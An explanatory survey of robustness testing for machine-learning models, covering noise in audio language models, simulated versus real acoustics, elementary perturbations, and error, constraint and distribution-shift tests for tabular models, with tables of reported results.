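Audio language models answer questions about a recording as well as transcribing it, which makes it possible to put one model through several tasks. Zhang and colleagues tested 11 such models on six tasks with recordings of animals, bad weather, classrooms and outdoor scenes in the background. These are the results for Qwen3-Omni:

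| Added noises | Word error rate | Spoken arithmetic | Questions about speech | Speaker's gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.7% | 91.0 | 81.0 | 95.9 |
| 1 | 5.7% | 63.0 | 80.8 | 92.5 |
| 2 | 48.4% | 40.0 | 81.0 | 91.3 |
| 3 | 259.6% | 18.0 | 75.7 | 88.4 |
| 4 | 557.2% | 5.0 | 73.5 | 88.9 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that noise harms reasoning more than perception. The table only partly supports this, since transcription, which they class as perception, collapses, while question answering suffers little. A simpler explanation is that arithmetic fails if the model mishears a single number, while other questions leave more room for guessing from context. The tasks also use different recordings. Whatever the cause, a noise result from one task is a poor guide to another, even for the same model.

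Adding noises also makes the background louder, so the experiment doesn't separate the effects of number and loudness. The kind of sound matters too, since Zhang and colleagues found voice-like noise, such as children playing, much more harmful than mechanical noise.

They also cleaned the recordings with standard noise-removal software, which often made the models perform worse. But Li and colleagues found that such software can help deepfake detectors. A tester should therefore run the battery on the whole system, including noise removal if the finished product will use it.

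Other tests of voice assistants also suggest that perturbations beyond plain noise matter. In *VCB Bench* (2025), echo and an unstable signal were the most disruptive environmental conditions. Echo cut the score of Step-Audio 2 mini from 76 to 38, while outdoor sounds had milder effects.

### Simulated and recorded sound

Saini and colleagues found that simulated rooms gave word error rates close to those from measured ones. They measured impulse responses in the office with the three wall treatments, simulated the responses at the same positions, and applied both sets to their clean speech. The average word error rate was 29.0% with the measured responses and 27.7% with the simulated ones, and no system differed by more than 2.8 points. This is good evidence that the simulation reproduces the room's acoustics accurately. But software also produced the "measured" recordings from clean speech,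 so the comparison doesn't account for changes in how people speak in a real room, such as raising their voices. It also covers only one office, and seven of the eight authors work for an acoustic simulation company.

*Realistic multi-microphone data simulation for distant speech recognition* (2017) compared recordings of people reading in a real apartment with simulated recordings, and found similar trends across several recognisers.

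The choice of background noise matters. *NOPE-HYPE* (2026) trained two speech models on 50 hours of speech with different kinds of added noise. Gaussian noise was a poor substitute for recordings of real surroundings, while noise from a structured simulator worked about as well as the recordings. Although this evidence concerns training rather than testing, it is a reason not to use Gaussian noise, usually the first entry in an image battery, to represent the noise of a busy street.

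Simulation works less well when the model depends on traces that equipment leaves in the sound. In a replay attack, somebody plays a recording of a customer's voice to a system that identifies people by voice. *ASVspoof 2021* (2022), the report on a competition to detect such attacks, compared real replays with simulated ones. The ten best detectors did much worse on the simulated replays, probably because the simulation lacked traces of real loudspeakers and rooms that help expose an attack. The report warns against using simulated data to estimate performance in real rooms unless the simulation reproduces the room and the devices faithfully.

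Synthetic clips can understate or overstate a model's accuracy on real recordings. In *SCENEBench*, models identified background sounds in 13.6% of synthetic mixtures but 45.0% of human recordings, possibly because people left gaps between the speech and the other sounds. On a task about how a noise moves, accuracy was 9.8% on synthetic clips, where the movement was exaggerated, and 3% on real ones. The 3% is a rough estimate because the real set had only 20 clips per model.

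Several effects also occur together in real places. *Mega-ASR* (2026) builds 54 compound scenarios, each combining two to five of seven basic effects, and keeps only physically plausible combinations, such as a distant voice with background noise in a church. It tunes the basic effects to match real recordings. A tester can use the same approach to avoid testing combinations that would not occur in practice.

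### The same disturbances on pictures and sound

A master's thesis from Chalmers University of Technology comes closest to a direct test of the transfer from images to sound. Hast and Lindevall (2020), in *Using elementary disturbances for testing of machine learning models*, turned every input into a plain list of numbers between 0 and 1. They then applied six disturbances that need no knowledge of what the numbers mean:

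- setting random numbers to 0, to 1 or to a random value (three disturbances)
- fading one input into another
- pushing all the numbers towards 0 or towards 1 (two disturbances)

The study tested 267 networks that classify small photographs and 480 that classify city sounds. For each input that a network classified correctly, it searched for the perturbation strength at which the network's answer changed.

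The same software worked on both, but it made a different kind of change to each. The sound networks receive a compact summary of the frequencies in each clip, and Hast and Lindevall altered this summary instead of the recording. Setting some of the summary's numbers to zero does not reproduce a dropout in the recording or anything else a faulty microphone would cause. They did this partly on purpose, to keep the simple disturbances from resembling the realistic ones they wanted to predict.

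The realistic disturbances were lens distortion, coloured boxes and a colour tint for pictures, and heavy compression and overlapping sounds for audio. Hast and Lindevall checked whether adding the simple tests predicted accuracy under these disturbances better than ordinary accuracy alone. For the colour tint, adding them reduced the prediction error by about 15%. For sound compressed to 2 kilobits per second, the reduction was 14%, but the networks were only about 13% accurate at that bitrate, close to the 10% or so expected from guessing among the ten classes. At 4 kilobits per second, the simple tests hardly helped.

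When Hast and Lindevall put pictures and sounds into one prediction formula, leaving out the simple tests roughly quadrupled the average error. Part of that increase may be because the simple tests show which networks handle pictures and which handle sound. Ordinary accuracy alone did slightly better at picking the stronger of two networks. Hast and Lindevall call it "unclear" whether simple disturbances can predict performance on unseen ones.

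Networks that tolerated the two pushing disturbances well tended to do better under most of the realistic disturbances for sound, but worse under those for pictures. A tester who reused the code unchanged and interpreted the scores the same way for both could therefore draw the wrong conclusion about which network is more robust.

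## Applying the method to tabular data

Berghoff and colleagues conjectured that the method might extend to sound "or even structured tabular data", though they sounded least sure about tables. Banks, hospitals and insurers keep many of their records in tables, where each row describes one case, such as a loan applicant, and each column holds one property, such as age or income.

Tables are harder to perturb sensibly than images. Pixels are all the same kind of number, so one noise setting suits the whole image, but table columns differ in unit and meaning. Adding 10 to an applicant's age of 30 is a large change, while adding 10 to a monthly income of 5,000 hardly matters. Many combinations of values are also impossible, such as an age of 30 with 25 years in the same job. Changed rows are also harder to check, because a person can see that a blurred stop sign is still a stop sign but can't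 tell at a glance whether a changed row should still get the same answer.

### A loan near the limit

Suppose a bank approves a loan if the applicant's monthly debt payments are under 40% of monthly income. One applicant pays 1,950 and earns 5,000, so the ratio is 39% and the bank approves. A tester lowers the income by 5%, to 4,750. The ratio rises to 41%, so a model that changes its decision from approval to refusal is correct.

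The size of a safe change depends on the row. This applicant's income can fall by just under 2.5% before the correct answer changes, while someone with the same income and payments of 1,000 could lose nearly half of it. If a test moves incomes by up to 5% in either direction, the correct answer can change for every applicant whose ratio lies between 38% and 42%.

If a test's changes to the data move 6% of applicants across the limit in the bank's rule, a model that follows the rule perfectly scores only 94% when the test expects unchanged decisions. A model that scored 100% would be making mistakes near the limit. The tester can fix this by applying the rule to each changed row and using the result as the new correct answer (a metamorphic relation).

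That works if the applicant really earns 4,750. If the income is still 5,000 and somebody mistyped it, the applicant should get the loan, but no model can detect the error from the row alone. As with the mirrored X-ray, the correct answer depends on what caused the change. The bank could send applicants close to the limit to a clerk, who asks for a payslip.

For most tabular models, no written rule determines the correct label. A typical model predicts whether a loan applicant will repay, and the label records whether they did. Nobody knows whether the same person would have repaid on an income 20% lower. The tester can therefore use only changes too small to affect the outcome, or errors in the record that don't alter the person's actual circumstances.

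### Errors that any table can have

Errors in the record are the closest thing tables have to basic tests, because they can occur whatever the model is for:

| Test | Example | What the tester sets |
|---|---|---|
| Missing value | age left blank | which column, and what the software fills in |
| Rounding | income of 4,983 becomes 5,000 | number of digits |
| Measurement error | blood pressure reads 3 points too high | size of the error in that column |
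| Unit mistake | yearly income in a monthly column | the factor, here 12 |
| Misspelt category | "self-employd" | number of wrong letters |
| Swapped columns | debt and income change places | which pair |

*A Catalog of Data Errors* (Bhadauria, Harmouch and colleagues, 2026) provides a longer list, defining 35 types of error and warning sign. Its running example is a staff table that includes a salary of −65,000 and another entered as "50k". It also covers disguised missing values, where somebody has typed "Unknown" or −99 instead of leaving the cell empty. The list serves much the same purpose for tabular data as the hazard catalogue does for cameras.

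*JENGA* (Schelter, Rukat and Biessmann, 2021) provides free software for several of these tests. It describes a real case in which an engineer replaced missing ages with zero, and the model treated those people as toddlers. The missing-value test should therefore cover both the model and the software that fills in missing values.

Measurement error has to fit each column. A simple method multiplies random noise $z$ by the column's standard deviation $s_j$ and a strength $k$:

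$$x_j' = x_j + k\, s_j\, z$$

Scaling noise to each column's spread makes it comparable across columns but not realistic, since incomes vary by thousands while a payslip is usually correct to the cent. The known error of the instrument or form is a better guide. Schelter and colleagues give their noise a standard deviation between 2 and 5, without a unit. In the column's own units, that noise would be too large for a star rating and negligible for an income. As a multiple of the column's spread, it would be far larger than most measurement errors.

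Severity can mean the size of each error or the number of errors. For example, *Quality Assessment of Tabular Data using Large Language Models and Code Generation* (2025) damages 10%, 20% or 30% of all cells. Schelter and colleagues let the user choose what share of rows to damage and how to select them. Rows can be selected at random, by the value in another column, or by the value to be damaged, as when high earners leave their income blank.

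One experiment removed values from four columns of a census table and measured how well a logistic regression, a simple non-neural model, still predicted high incomes. Missing values for marital status harmed predictions the most, while missing values for type of employer did almost no harm. None of the three methods for filling in missing values was best in every case, so a tester has to test each column with each method.

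A second experiment added a program that checks incoming data against a list of permitted types and values. Schelter and colleagues applied 250 random errors to a model that predicts whether readers find a video game review helpful, and counted an error as harmful if performance fell by more than 3%:

| | Check raised an alarm | Check raised no alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 88 | 48 |
| Harmless | 39 | 75 |

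The check missed about a third of the harmful errors, including star ratings multiplied by 10 or more, because it had no maximum set for ratings. Many data errors, such as a salary of −65,000, should trigger an alarm instead of being left for the model to interpret, so the tester should run the battery on the model and its checks together.

An error can also be labelled harmless just because it is rare. Noise in the star ratings counted as harmful when it affected 25% of rows and harmless when it affected 16%, although predictions for the affected reviews may have been equally bad in both cases. The robustness score avoids this if the tester applies the error to every row in turn and counts the rows that withstand it.

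### Tests that need knowledge of the source

Real errors often follow patterns that a general tool doesn't produce. *Stress-Testing ML Pipelines with Adversarial Data Corruption* (2025) argues that errors in real tables are rarely tidy or independent, and searches for harmful patterns such as missing values concentrated in one demographic group. A tester who knows where the data comes from can start with the likely failures there, such as a branch office that skips a question or a laboratory that changes its equipment.

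In tables of gut bacteria, for example, each column gives the amount of one kind of bacterium, and many values are zero. *Are Tabular Foundation Models Robust to Realistic Query Distribution Shifts* (2026) altered such tables in three ways: it removed abundant but uninformative bacteria, added zeros, and replaced zeros with false positive amounts. All three lowered performance on six datasets. The false amounts consistently did the most harm, even though the most informative columns stayed intact and changing a zero to a small number would be a trivial error in most other tables.

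Whole columns can also disappear, for instance when a sensor fails. *TabFSBench* (Cheng, Jia and colleagues, 2025) removed columns from 12 datasets at test time and filled the gaps with each column's average or most common value from training. On yes-or-no tasks, LightGBM, a widely used tree-based model, lost 6.5% of its accuracy when a fifth of the columns were gone and 31% when four fifths were. A plain neural network lost 2.4% and 18.5%. Losses grew roughly linearly with the importance of the missing columns.

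The most extreme setting removes every column. All rows are then identical, so a model makes the same prediction for every row, and its accuracy is the share of rows for which that prediction is correct. A tester should leave this setting out. The useful settings remove columns that would fail together because they come from the same sensor or supplier.

### Keeping changed rows possible

A tester who changes values deliberately, instead of imitating an error, needs written constraints. For the loan table they might look like this:

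| Kind of constraint | Meaning | Written form |
|---|---|---|
| Range | applicants are adults | 18 ≤ age ≤ 100 |
| Order | nobody started work before 15 | years in job ≤ age − 15 |
| Calculated column | the ratio follows from two others | ratio = debt / income |
| If–then | a late payment has a date | late payments > 0 → date filled in |
| Fixed column | the bank sets the application number | new value = old value |

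The tester changes only the columns that can vary, recalculates the columns that depend on them, and discards any row that still breaks a constraint. Recalculation is easy to forget. If the tester lowers the income to 4,750 but leaves the stored ratio at 39%, a model that relies on the ratio column will still approve and will seem robust on a row that could not exist.

Some tests should violate the constraints on purpose. For example, a tester can enter a negative salary, which breaks the range rule, to see whether the system rejects it.

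Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *TabularBench*, wrote between 7 and 360 constraints for each of five datasets. In a set of web addresses, for example, the host name can't be longer than the whole address, and an address that contains "http" must also contain a slash. They then attacked neural networks with changes that respected these constraints. On loan data, two networks with similar accuracy before the attack differed greatly under it. TabTransformer went from recognising 69.5% of the loans that should be refused to recognising 7.9%, while STG went from 66.4% to 53.6%.

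Attacks that ignored the constraints gave misleading results. For networks with ordinary training, Simonetto and colleagues found no relation between robustness to those attacks and robustness to realistic ones. They reasonably count an impossible row as a failed attack, but this means a weak search can make a model look robust. Testers should therefore report how many valid variants of each row they tried.

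### Models made of decision trees

The robustness score depends only on a model's inputs and outputs, so a tester can calculate it for any model, including non-neural models such as logistic regression and decision trees. The search for failures is harder to transfer.

Suppose a decision tree asks whether income is below 4,800. If income falls from 5,000 to 4,801, the answer stays the same, but a further fall of 2 can flip the decision. XGBoost, another common model for tables, adds up the outputs of many small trees:

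$$F(x) = \sum_t v_t(x)$$

Each output $v_t$ is constant between thresholds, so the total moves in steps, like a staircase. This affects the score in several ways.

Testing a few evenly spaced perturbation strengths can miss a narrow step in the model's output. Suppose a model approves an applicant who earns 5,000, refuses anyone between 4,760 and 4,790 because of a few odd training cases, and approves again below that. A tester who tries 4,950, 4,900, 4,850, 4,800 and 4,750 finds no failure and counts the row as robust.

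But the tester can also read the thresholds from the model and try one value on each step. For a single numerical column, this gives the exact score instead of an upper limit. The exact score is usually infeasible to compute for an image model. Thresholds on calculated columns count too. For our applicant, a threshold of 40% on a ratio becomes a threshold of 4,875 on income. The method takes much more computation with several columns. Twenty thresholds in each of five columns give $21^5$, or about 4 million, combinations per row.

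Steps also defeat attacks that follow the model's gradient, the direction in which its output changes fastest. On a flat step the gradient is zero, so the attack has nothing to follow. Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, could therefore use only the search half of their combined attack on trees. They also tested TabPFN and TabICL, which are tabular foundation models: networks pre-trained on large numbers of artificial tables that predict new rows from a set of labelled examples, without further training. Dividing each model's result under attack by its result before gives approximately the share of correct answers that survived:

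| Model | Type | Loans | Phishing addresses | Intensive care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STG | neural network | 80% | 61% | 82% |
| Random forest | trees | 43% | 50% | 22% |
| XGBoost | trees | 15% | 17% | 44% |
| TabPFN (version 2) | foundation model | 15% | 26% | 44% |
| TabICL | foundation model | 17% | 21% | 40% |

The random forest is less robust on loans than it seemed, because attacking it directly missed many failures. Djilani and colleagues also tested it on loan rows altered to fool a neural network called VIME. Only about 10% of its correct answers stayed correct, compared with 43% under the direct attack. A tester with a tree model should also try rows made to fool other models.

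If a tree's highest income threshold is below 50,000, a unit mistake that turns 50,000 into 5,000,000 doesn't change its output, whereas a linear model's output keeps growing with income. Scaling an ordinary income by 10, 100 and 1,000 may therefore provide three different tests for a linear model but only one for a tree.

### Noise and foundation models

The evidence on foundation models under ordinary disturbance looks mixed, partly because studies disturb different parts of the data. *Noise Immunity in In-Context Tabular Learning* (2026) added irrelevant and correlated columns and mislabelled some examples, and TabPFN's performance stayed high. In the gut bacteria study, the software altered only the new rows, not the examples, and performance fell. A model that performs well despite useless columns may still perform poorly when the columns it uses contain false values.

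Changing the scale of values may not matter if their order stays the same. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) compared TabPFN with XGBoost on 49 datasets. When the values were cubed, XGBoost's mean score stayed at 0.828, while TabPFN's fell from 0.854 to 0.848. Trees choose thresholds by order, so XGBoost's result is expected if both training and test rows were cubed. However, two other order-preserving changes hurt both models, so keeping the order does not always protect XGBoost in practice.

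*Xiaomi-TabLDM* (2026), a developer's report on its own foundation model, says that existing benchmarks don't fully show how such models respond to disturbance. Its noise test isolates the effect of noise by using artificial data and changing nothing else. The new model did well, but artificial tables can't show how it would handle the mistakes people make when entering real data.

### When the place or the year changes

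All these tests alter rows and assume that the link between a row and its outcome stays the same, but that link often changes. For example, two applicants with identical rows may have different chances of repaying if rents have doubled where one of them lives. Altering the old rows can't reveal this because they don't record the change in rents.

Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023), in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, trained models on one group of cases and tested them on another. Well-tuned tree models lost this much accuracy on some of the 15 tasks:

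| Prediction | What differs between the groups | Points lost |
|---|---|---|
| Pupil's next answer is correct | school | 34.5 |
| Customer repays a home equity loan | outside estimate of risk | 22.6 |
| Person has public health insurance | disability | 14.5 |
| Patient dies in hospital | type of insurance | 6.3 |
| Person voted | region | 2.6 |
| Income is above a limit | region | 1.3 |

Gardner and colleagues kept only tasks with a clear loss, so these losses don't measure how often a move causes trouble. Across 19 methods, accuracy before and after the shift correlated at 0.81, and no method consistently beat ordinary tree models. Methods designed for robustness tended to narrow the gap between the two accuracies by doing worse on the familiar group, much like the detector trained on repainted photographs.

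The size of the loss depends heavily on the measure. Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models*, tested nine foundation models on three of these tasks, including the home equity loans, and found gaps of only 0.003 to 0.060. They measured the area under the ROC curve, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. A model can keep that ranking while its accuracy falls sharply, because the share of good customers has changed and its cut-off no longer fits. The models differ too, but a bank that approves loans at a fixed cut-off should check accuracy as well as ranking.

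Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Distribution Shifts*, compared 172 pairs of groups and found that the most common kind of shift was a change in the link between inputs and outcome. Methods designed for robustness did no better than ordinary ones. A missing column can cause this kind of shift. Suppose a model that predicts income from age, education and occupation is used in a new region, where pay also depends on how well people speak a second language. If the table has no column for that, more noise tests will not reveal the missing information.

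Disturbed rows deserve most of the testing effort when people type the data by hand, several systems pass it along, or applicants have a reason to cheat. A test on a new group matters more when the system moves to another region or hospital, or when prices and rules change. That test requires labelled cases from the new group. With 200 cases and an accuracy of 80%, the 95% confidence interval is about 5.5 percentage points either way, which is narrow enough to detect a loss of 10 points but not one of 2.

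*Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift* (2025) relays the argument that all tables are tied to a date, so testers should check for changes over time by training on earlier rows and testing on later ones. A random split mixes the years and hides the change. Testing this way is difficult for loans, because the bank won't know the full outcome of a three-year loan for three years. For this year's applicants, the bank may only be able to run tests with disturbed rows.
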